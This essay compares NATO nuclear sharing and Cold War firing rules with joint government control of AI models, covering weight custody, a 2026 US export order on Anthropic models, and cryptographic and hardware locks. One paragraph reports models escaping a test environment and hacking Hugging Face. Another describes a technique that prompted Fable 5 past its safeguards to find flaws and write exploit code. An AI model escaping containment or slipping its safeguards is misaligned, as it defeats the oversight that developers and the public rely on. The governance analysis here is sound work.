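The Soviet Union officially considered the MLF to be proliferation regardless of its firing rule, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, apparently viewed the force more favourably in private. After Khrushchev's removal in 1964, the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka told his party's central committee that Khrushchev had thought the MLF might let the Americans restrain West Germany and prevent it from getting its own bomb. The speech appears in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*. Gomułka was criticising a fallen rival, so his account needs some caution, but his own government had opposed the MLF and had no obvious reason to invent a Soviet argument in its favour.

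If the United States alone kept its veto, it could not be outvoted, but the allies would get little for their money. They would pay for ships and supply sailors, but could not fire the missiles without American consent or stop the United States and enough other members from firing them. Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they realised this. Merchant replied that they would pay a lot for "first-class citizenship". Smith listed other benefits: the fleet would put more nuclear missiles under the European command, teach Europeans to operate them and strengthen America's moral obligation to retaliate if an enemy attacked a fellow member.

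British ministers raised a more basic objection in talks with American officials in late 1964, according to records released by the National Security Archive. Denis Healey, the defence minister, said any joint force would be only a fraction of American nuclear strength. Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, added that putting mixed crews in charge of one wing of Minuteman missiles would not give them control of the rest. George Ball, the MLF's leading advocate in the State Department, replied that the Germans wanted something in Europe that was not clearly under American physical control. Healey suspected that those who insisted on this hoped the United States would eventually give up its veto.

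Healey and Gordon Walker's point applied to every firing rule. As the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had written in 1961, joint controls could not guarantee either that the NATO force would respond to an attack or that America's own bombers would hold back. A veto over the MLF would not have protected an ally from American escalation, and a majority vote to fire 200 missiles could not have replaced the American guarantee.

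Even deciding which countries would have a vote was difficult. The British wanted to keep the force outside SACEUR's command, partly because France might otherwise claim a legal right to veto its use, according to another record from the National Security Archive. France had refused to join and would not have paid for the fleet.

### Why the allies settled for consultation

The governments never got as far as choosing a firing rule. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, a study based on Dutch cabinet minutes, shows how other disputes overtook the project. The Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages of the MLF, all of them political. The defence minister called it "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", because the allies already had more than enough nuclear weapons and the fleet would take money from conventional forces. The cabinet joined the talks in November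 1963 without committing to the fleet.

By late 1964 France was threatening to stop participating in the European Economic Community over a dispute about grain prices. The Dutch prime minister feared that the MLF, which was meant to hold the alliance together, would drive France further away. Britain's new Labour government then proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which the Wilson Center suggests may have been intended to kill the original plan. On 17 December Johnson ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement, and he leaked the order to make sure they complied. The *New York Times* published its obituary for the MLF a year later, although the plan remained formally on the agenda into 1966.

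Kennedy had asked for an alternative as early as February 1963. His advisers suggested combining existing national forces with more consultation and representation for the allies. In mid-1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed a committee of defence ministers to discuss nuclear policy, which led to the Nuclear Planning Group. By April 1966 Johnson's senior advisers agreed to concentrate on consultation, according to the US State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*.

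The Wilson Center takes the Nuclear Planning Group's relatively easy development as a sign that allies strongly wanted nuclear cooperation. The group was also much easier to accept than joint ownership, because it did not require the allies to buy ships, the United States to change its custody laws, or anyone to agree on voting rules for firing a missile. Dropping joint ownership also removed an obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

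Consultation left the American veto in place and gave allies a regular chance to influence plans before a crisis. The allies gave up the possibility of shared control over firing the weapons, which the United States had never really offered. Consultation also separated policy from operations. Mattelaer notes that the group's political work requires unanimity, but technical work on the weapons under the bilateral agreements does not. A disagreement over policy therefore need not stop Belgium and the United States from maintaining their arrangement at Kleine Brogel.

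### The arithmetic of consent

To compare the MLF's possible firing rules, suppose each government consents to a justified use of nuclear weapons with probability 0.9 and to an unjustified use with probability 0.1. Suppose also that in either case the governments decide independently of one another.

Under unanimity, we multiply the probabilities. Five governments would all consent to a justified use with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.59. Under a threshold rule, an action needs the consent of at least *k* of *n* parties. If the threshold is three of five, we add the chances that exactly three, four or five governments consent:

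10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

There are ten ways to choose the three governments that consent and five ways to choose four. Swapping 0.1 and 0.9 in the same calculation gives the probability of unjustified use.

| Consent needed | Justified use goes ahead | Unjustified use goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Two of two | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Five of five | 0.59 | 0.00001 |
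| Three of five | 0.991 | 0.0086 |
| The United States and any two of four allies | 0.897 | 0.0052 |
| Fifteen of fifteen | 0.21 | Practically zero |

Requiring unanimity gives excellent negative control, but the chance of blocking a justified use rises quickly as governments are added. Five governments would block one about 41 per cent of the time, and the 15 that Kennedy mentioned would do so nearly 80 per cent of the time. Requiring three of five governments to agree is better than relying on a single government, both for negative control and for allowing justified use, because one or two mistaken governments cannot decide the outcome.

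The United States would still have had reason to reject it. The calculation treats all five governments as interchangeable, but the United States would have supplied the missiles and would probably have faced much of the retaliation. A rule requiring consent from the United States and any two allies would have been nearly as reliable as American control alone, and about 20 times better at preventing unjustified use. Under this compromise, no single ally would have had a veto, and the allies still could not have fired without American consent, even if they all agreed.

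### When governments influence one another

The weakest assumption in these figures is that each government would judge independently. NATO governments would have seen much of the same intelligence and received a request for nuclear use from the same commander. If that request exaggerated how badly the battle was going, as staff officers had practised doing in the 1968 exercise, several governments could have made the same mistake. Requiring a fifth government's approval adds little protection when all five rely on the same false report.

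Governments also pressure one another. In 1964 the United States and Britain asked the Netherlands to host a conference on the MLF before the Dutch cabinet had decided whether to join. The Dutch declined, but their prime minister had argued the year before that they should take part in any nuclear arrangement to avoid being left out. Adenauer's letter shows why allies would be particularly likely to follow the United States. If they needed its larger forces to survive the consequences of firing, voting against its advice would be dangerous even when the rules allowed it.

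Suppose instead that half the time all five governments adopt the American decision, and otherwise they decide independently. Under unanimity, the probability that justified use goes ahead rises from 0.59 to 0.75, but the probability of unjustified use rises 5,000-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.05. If only three of the five must agree, the probability of unjustified use rises from 0.0086 to 0.054. The two rules now carry almost the same risk of unjustified use, because most of that risk comes from an American mistake that the other governments copy.

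The figure of one half is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. Governments that influence each other can also all fail to act. In November 1964 the Dutch foreign minister told his cabinet that it did not need to decide on the MLF yet, because the British first had to negotiate with the Americans and then with the Germans. That decision was about joining a force and could wait for months. In a crisis lasting hours, governments waiting for each other could have the same effect as vetoes.

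### Starting and stopping

The probabilities so far concern starting an action. Governments also need a rule for stopping an action already under way, which can differ from the rule for starting it. A system could require many governments to consent before an action starts but let any one government stop it. This suits actions that are dangerous to start but safe to interrupt, such as sending missile ships on a threatening patrol.

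Nobody could recall a Polaris missile after launch, so any right to stop it had to be used beforehand. But governments can reverse many of the steps that forces take before firing. When Britain readied its Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a separate stopping rule could have let either the British or the American government order them to stand down.

The MLF's planners never fully developed the distinction between approving an action and halting it. Smith's proposal separated firing from less dangerous decisions by how many governments had to agree to each, but it did not specify who could halt an action already agreed. The right to withdraw British bombers or American submarines was closer to a rule for stopping, but each government could withdraw only its own contribution.

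Giving every member the right to stop an action can cancel the benefit of a threshold. Suppose three of five governments vote to send the fleet on patrol and the other two object. If either can immediately order it home, the patrol needs all five to agree, and the chance that a justified patrol continues falls from 0.991 to 0.59. One solution is for a single objection to pause an action for a fixed time, after which three governments would have to vote to resume it. This gives the objector time to present new evidence but does not let it block the majority indefinitely. It works only if a pause does little harm, which might be true of a patrol in peacetime but not of ships escaping an attack.

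The members would also have to decide what the fleet should do if it loses contact with one government. If it must stop, an enemy can stop it by cutting a communications link. If it may continue until it receives an objection, an enemy can cut the same link to prevent that government from objecting.

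## What the warhead, the code and the aircraft would be in an AI system

Governments could split control of a nuclear strike because the bomb, the code and the aircraft were separate. An AI system also has separable parts. A developer trains a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips, which produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users never receive a copy. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the developer runs the model and returns the answers.

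| In nuclear sharing | In an AI system | Where the match holds | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Model weights | The dangerous capability is there, and the holder can deny it to others | Anyone with access to the file can copy it |
| Code for the lock | Decryption key or operating licence | The holder of the weights needs it before using them | A licence does not physically stop anyone |
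| Aircraft | Data centres and connected tools | Their owner can withhold them | The holder of the weights may have other data centres |
| Custodians and crews | Staff who guard and run the model, and people who give it tasks | Either group can refuse an order | A model with tools can take steps that nobody approved |

The weights are the closest match to the warhead. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the architecture, the design they fit into, make up the entire working model. A government with the only copies of the weights could keep the model from everyone else, just as the American squadron at Kleine Brogel keeps the bombs from the Belgians.

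An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the decryption key, so encryption resembles a coded lock. One partner could hold the file and another the key. An operating licence is weaker, because it only makes it illegal to run the model without permission. It is more like the American promise about cruise missiles in Britain, although a government can punish a company much more easily than Britain could have punished the United States.

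Data centres resemble the aircraft because their owner can refuse to run the model, but refusing may have little effect. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. If a European government switched off its data centre, the United States could run another copy of the weights at home, much as it could load a bomb on one of its own aircraft. A partner could also control the tools that let the model run programs or reach other computers. Without them, the model could describe a cyberattack but not carry it out.

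The comparison with nuclear sharing is weakest for the operators. An F-16 cannot take off without its pilot, whereas a model connected to tools can take many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, models that the American developer OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe this as a loss of control in *Access is Not Safety* and mention three similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, another American company. In such a case, a model could act even if every government's operators withheld consent.

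### The American order of June 2026

A dispute over two Anthropic models showed how exposed foreign users are when they hold none of these parts. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair the flaws before attackers found them. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access too. According to the technology news site The Next Web, they had learned that the model had found weaknesses in systems that European banks and public bodies rely on.

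On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. CPO Magazine lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add NATO. They write that these bodies received Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic's announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), concerns Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came out only on 9 June, together with Fable 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

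At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

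Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, as Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Lutnick gave no details of how they might do so. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

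Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any such trick. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

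Anthropic's later tests supported its account of the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. It also said the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

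Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the department had based it on its own assessment of how dangerous it would be to let the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had carried out the analysis, he pointed to the same testing centre. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how serious the government thought the flaw was.

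On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Around 100 organisations regained access, as Engadget reports in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Customers could use both models again from 1 July.

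The order raised a legal question much like the one about "transfer" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had previously said that using software remotely was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that person.

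The United States defends nuclear sharing by arguing that it transfers nothing as long as it keeps possession and control of the bomb. In June 2026 it treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export even though the weights never left their custodian. Export law and the treaty define their terms differently, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But states sharing a model would have to settle in advance whether a partner that can use the model without ever holding its weights has received anything.

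### The allies' position compared with a host nation's

Belgium supplies an aircraft that the planned strike needs, whereas European users of Mythos supplied nothing the Americans needed. American agencies were testing the model for cyber defence and digital espionage, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, and no ally could have stopped them by declining to use it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe's access as "licensed by a foreign government, and revocable at that government's discretion". When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June.

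American customers had also lost both models, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer with reliable identity checks could have cut off only the allies.

It is less clear how much the allies lost. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that removing the two models "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe lost access ten days after getting it. But the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available. ENISA and NATO had joined a programme that offered Mythos Preview, so they may have kept the model they already had. Even so, the order supports the broader warning in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, that the United States can deprive allies of a leading model overnight.

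The allies had no equivalent of the Nuclear Planning Group for AI. Kessler testified that a letter of this kind does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense or Energy departments, so neither the allies nor the American officials responsible for alliances had a guaranteed say.

European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at that month's G7 summit in France but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI. Before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, told Politico that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus.

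Britain was somewhat better placed, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Like a seat on NATO's High Level Group, this role gave Britain early information but nothing it could withhold.

The American government also had less direct control over Mythos 5 than it has over a nuclear bomb. A private company, rather than an American military unit, had custody of the model, and the government had no lock on the weights. It relied on Anthropic to obey the law, which Anthropic did. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Allies who wanted a share of control would have to bind the company as well as the American government, because a promise from Washington would not stop a developer from running its own copy.

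### Copies of the weights

A bomb can be in only one place, so if a Belgian crew has it, the Americans do not, and an inspector can count the bombs left in the vaults. A partner who copies a file of model weights takes nothing away from the other holders, who may never notice. An inspector who finds every listed copy still cannot show that there are no others.

Copying also makes a failure of custody much worse. A Belgian pilot who disobeyed orders after take-off could misuse one bomb on one flight, but a government with an unencrypted copy of the weights and its own data centre could run the model as often as it liked, for years, and pass it on. The other partners would have no practical way to take the capability back, so split custody over that model would end.

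Split custody can still work until a partner gets such a copy, but it has to be designed to prevent copying. The partners would have to keep the weights encrypted in storage and run them only where no single government could extract them. They would also have to set up split custody before training ended. If an American company trained the model alone and then handed out shares of a key, its partners would have to trust that it had deleted its own complete copy.

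Outsiders are a threat too. A report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites this finding as a reason for governments to become more involved. Joint control by several governments would bring that help, but if each partner stored its own copy, thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

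A partner might not need the weights to copy the model. Distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. Nuclear sharing has no equivalent, since a pilot learns almost nothing about building a B61 by carrying one. Partners could limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns, but anyone who can use the model would still learn something about how to imitate it.

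### Consent to continuous use

A nuclear release covers one strike, but a model like Fable 5 answers requests all day, and two governments cannot approve each request. They would have to agree in advance who may use the model, for what purposes and for how long. Each government could still refuse to agree to those terms.

Because an AI system is used continuously, a government that controls a necessary part of it can also change its mind and stop the system before the next answer. Permission could expire every week unless both governments renewed it. Anthropic's response to the June order showed that a developer can withdraw a model from all its customers very quickly, at least when the developer runs every copy itself.

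A government that gives standing permission for "cyber defence" in general may never hear about a particular operation it would have opposed. The partners could reserve their separate consent for the most dangerous tasks and let routine work continue without it, but they would then need a way to decide which tasks are the most dangerous.

Anthropic already sorts requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it. A shared system could instead send the blocked request to the partner governments for approval.

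The governments' control would then be only as good as the classifier. According to Anthropic, its new classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in 100, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that the few answers its classifier misses may be too vague to help an attacker. Still, an error rate that would be tolerable for a single decision becomes a serious problem when people can keep trying. A shared model would need a limit on attempts, like the one in modern coded locks, for example by suspending users whose requests the classifier keeps blocking.

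### Civilian and military use of the same model

Belgium can keep its F-16s from flying a nuclear mission without disrupting anyone's work, because nuclear bombs have no everyday use. Fable 5, by contrast, was a commercial product for the general public. Even the specialised skill of the Mythos models is useful to both sides of a cyberattack, because attackers exploit the same flaws that defenders repair. By early June, Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. A government that shut down such a model to prevent an attack would also interrupt the repairs.

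Using a veto over the whole model would therefore do a lot of damage, and the other partners might doubt that a government would ever use it. They would also have to worry that a government could try to win concessions in a trade dispute by threatening to withhold its consent, because businesses that relied on the model would feel the loss at once.

One solution is to require joint consent only for the most dangerous version of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how this could work, with one underlying model serving different users under different safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce let vetted organisations use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, which had more safeguards but was meant for the public. However, whoever held the weights could run the shared model without Fable's safeguards, so the partners would need joint custody of the weights even if ordinary users never needed joint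 permission. Mixing civilian and military uses therefore makes split custody more complicated and more expensive, but still possible.

### Equivalent models elsewhere

A veto over one model matters less if the partner that wants to act can use another. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Its tests of the Amazon report show only that other models could reproduce one modest result, not that they equalled Mythos 5, which Anthropic still considered the best at finding and exploiting flaws. But if the prediction was roughly right, an agreement covering one model could lose much of its value within a year.

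The American government would have the widest choice of substitutes. On the day the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. A European veto over Anthropic's models would not have applied to GPT-5.6.

Allies can prepare substitutes too. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends that Europe maintain "AI latency", meaning the experts, chips and data to build a good-enough model quickly if it lost access to the best ones. Europe would start from models whose weights anyone can download. The idea is based on countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has much of the industry and material needed to make them. Latency would soften the effect of another order like the one in June, but it would not let Europe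 stop the United States from using an American model.

Whether substitute models defeat split custody depends on what the partners want from it. If they want to stop one another from carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack, the agreement must cover every model that could do it, including those of private companies. If they want to ensure that a system they paid for together is never used without their consent, equivalent models elsewhere do not undermine that aim. They would still have to revise the agreement as the technology spread, or they might end up guarding a model that anyone could match.

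### Which objections to nuclear analogies apply

Some researchers doubt that nuclear history can guide AI policy at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions or domestic safety rules. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology that changes quickly, is hard to detect and comes mostly from private companies. Governments also disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain.

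Hatz answers that many of these works do not depend on a close resemblance. Nuclear history also offers useful concepts, examples of failure and precedents for ambitious proposals. One failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

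*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues more forcefully against the comparison. It describes non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but according to the commentary, nothing in AI does. Advanced chips come closest, since a single Taiwanese company makes most of them, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers to China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The commentary favors building instead on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that many countries already have.

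The argument about the cartel is a strong objection to a treaty against the spread of AI, but a much weaker one to split custody, which requires the partners to control only their own system. The arrangement at Kleine Brogel never depended on preventing the Soviet Union from having nuclear bombs. The lack of a scarce ingredient matters for split custody mainly if a partner can build its own substitute. Disagreement about risk is also less of an obstacle, because only a handful of partners would have to agree, not most of the world.

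Other objections apply to both a treaty and joint control. Because AI has so many uses, a treaty is hard to enforce and a partner would lose a lot by using its veto. Private companies can undermine either arrangement if governments do not control the weights. Partners can check a data centre they own together more easily than inspectors can search the world for secret projects, but the partners still could not rule out hidden copies.

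The AI Frontiers article also argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. A Belgian F-16 without an American bomb has no nuclear capability. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June still had Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the difference in performance. A government that blocked a shared model might likewise leave its partners with something nearly as good, so its veto could be weaker than a veto over a bomb.

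Hardly any of this debate concerns nuclear sharing. Hatz's review does not discuss it, and it seems that nobody has yet published a detailed comparison between NATO's arrangement and joint control of an AI model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wrote about NATO's access to Mythos for an audience of nuclear disarmament scholars, but they do not make the comparison either. They propose that mid-sized states build models together. The closest American-led idea, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is for the United States and its allies to train advanced models jointly. Ward-Jackson and McBride borrow from NATO's Article 5, its promise of collective defence, rather than from nuclear sharing. They see Article 5 as a model for deciding when Europe should start building a replacement.

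The study closest to the mechanics of sharing is one by Ding from 2024. According to Hatz, it used American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China to assess proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. States that split custody of an AI system would have the same problem with any lock on its weights. A government would have to trust whoever built the lock unless it could inspect it, and inspecting it might show the government how to get around it.

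## Technical ways to make a model run only with several governments' consent

Encrypting a model's weights protects several governments only if none of them can decrypt the weights alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, now known as secret sharing, for splitting a key so that no one holder can use it alone. Governments could encrypt the weights, split the decryption key and each keep a part. The harder problem is running the model, because someone or something must first put the key back together.

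### Secret sharing

Suppose three governments want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They calculate modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. A dealer they all trust picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The dealer then gives each government the line's value at a different point.

| Government | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
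|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody receives. A and B can find it by comparing their shares, 10 and 2, which are one step apart on the line. The slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the secret, one step back from A's share, is 10 − 3 = 7. B and C can do the same. Their slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from B's share is 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

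A cannot learn anything about the secret from its share alone. The share of 10 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, a secret of 4 with a slope of 6, and a secret of 0 with a slope of 10. Each secret from 0 to 10 goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share makes no secret more likely than any other, and a faster computer would not help A. A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values instead of 11, but the argument is the same. To require three governments instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

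Secret sharing takes almost no computation, and until the first use it ensures that the key to a model's weights can be rebuilt only if a set number of governments combine their shares. But if governments A and B rebuild the key on A's computer and decrypt the weights there, A can save a copy of the key or the weights. B cannot then withdraw its consent, because deleting its share does not affect A's copy. The dealer, which splits the key into shares, is another weak point because it knew the key from the start.

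### Threshold signatures

Governments can avoid rebuilding a key if they use it only to sign approvals. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check. With a threshold signature, the key stays split among the parties even while they sign.

To see how this works with the shares above, suppose the message "run the model this week" corresponds to the number 4. A valid approval is 4 times the key, so 4 × 7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. On this line, the key always equals twice A's share minus B's share. A therefore multiplies its share by 2 and by 4, which gives 80, or 3 modulo 11. B multiplies its share by −1 and by 4, which gives −8, also 3 modulo 11. The contributions add up to 6, the correct approval, and neither government has revealed its share. With numbers this simple, anyone could find the key by dividing the approval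 by 4. Real schemes mask each contribution with random numbers and use arithmetic that is practically impossible to reverse.

Each approval covers one message, so consent for this week does not carry over to the next. But a signature only proves consent and does not enforce it. A government with an unencrypted copy of the weights could run them without a signature. Enforcement requires a component that works only after verifying a valid signature, and the partners must trust whoever builds and controls that component.

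Signing takes little computation. A compact circuit for checking a standard type of signature needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). Signing with split keys is also fairly mature, since companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers already do it. A simpler alternative is for each government to sign with its own key and for the gatekeeper to count the signatures.

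### Protected hardware

A gatekeeper could be the chip that runs the model. Intel and Nvidia sell processors with a walled-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner and other programs are not supposed to be able to read. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs a report, which someone far away can check against the manufacturer's key. Three governments could use it in five steps:

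1. They inspect the software that will run the model and agree on its digital fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The chip loads the software and signs a report containing the fingerprint.
3. Each government checks the report.
4. Two governments send their key shares, encrypted so that only this chip can read them.
5. The chip rebuilds the key inside the protected area, decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests.

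If the system works as intended, no government ever has the whole key or a readable copy of the weights. The approved software has no function for exporting the key or the weights, and the chip loses the key when it loses power, so the governments must consent again for every restart.

This arrangement requires trust in three parties. The first is the chip maker, which signs every report with its key and could therefore certify a fake chip as real. Intel and Nvidia are American companies, so European partners would depend on American technology, as Belgium depends on American locks at Kleine Brogel. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly the American government can give a company orders.

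The partners must also trust the data-centre host to some extent. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that on Nvidia's B300 systems, the host runs the software that sets up connections between chips, and the signed reports do not cover that software. Finally, the partners depend on the author of the program that handles the weights, because the report identifies the program without showing that it is safe. If the program contains a hidden way to export the weights, the hardware will protect that code too.

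Researchers have published successful attacks on several kinds of protected hardware. Some of these attacks need physical access, which a government that hosts the chips would have, so it might eventually extract the weights.

#### What protection costs

Protected hardware slows a model only slightly when the software is well configured. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of output on Nvidia's H100 chips. Results for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips vary more. Yin and Wang found losses of 13 to 27 per cent on the B300. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured losses on the similar B200 of 1 to 3 per cent with carefully configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software.

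These figures conflict less than they seem to. Both Blackwell teams found that the chips calculate almost as fast with protection as without it. The delay comes from moving data across encrypted connections, which standard software does inefficiently. Yin and Wang closed 57 per cent of the gap in one test by changing one setting. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, but the ETH Zurich result also suggests that a loss below 10 per cent is realistic.

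Asad and Grunseid's main results come from a model with 229 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), run on four or eight chips. The largest model on their list had 397 billion parameters. They did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

Asad and Grunseid found that training inside protected hardware was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Partners could train a model this way so that no company ever held a complete readable copy. However, Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion parameters on a single server, and they did not measure the overhead of encrypted traffic between servers. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in many servers.

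Cloud companies already rent out protected hardware, but it is usually meant to protect a customer from the company that owns the machine, which is easier than protecting governments from one another. Allies also cannot add it to someone else's model on their own. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten cryptographic and hardware defences against the provider of an AI service and found that none works without the provider's cooperation. European users of Mythos could have benefited from such a system only if Anthropic had agreed to run it.

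### Licences that run out

Once a protected chip has the key, the governments have no further say until the chip restarts. A time-limited licence would require them to consent again while the model is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence as a temporary password that lets a chip do a set amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another.

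Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security circuits on every AI chip. Each would control a function the chip needs, such as routing data. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its work allowance, which falls as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

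The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A chip also starts with no allowance each time it turns on. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the parts those circuits control. If several governments held shares of the signing key, none of them could issue a licence alone.

Ten thousand of the circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The bigger drawback is that the system could stop by accident. A broken connection could delay a licence renewal, and if the issuers lost every copy of their keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends backup keys in several places and licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair a connection.

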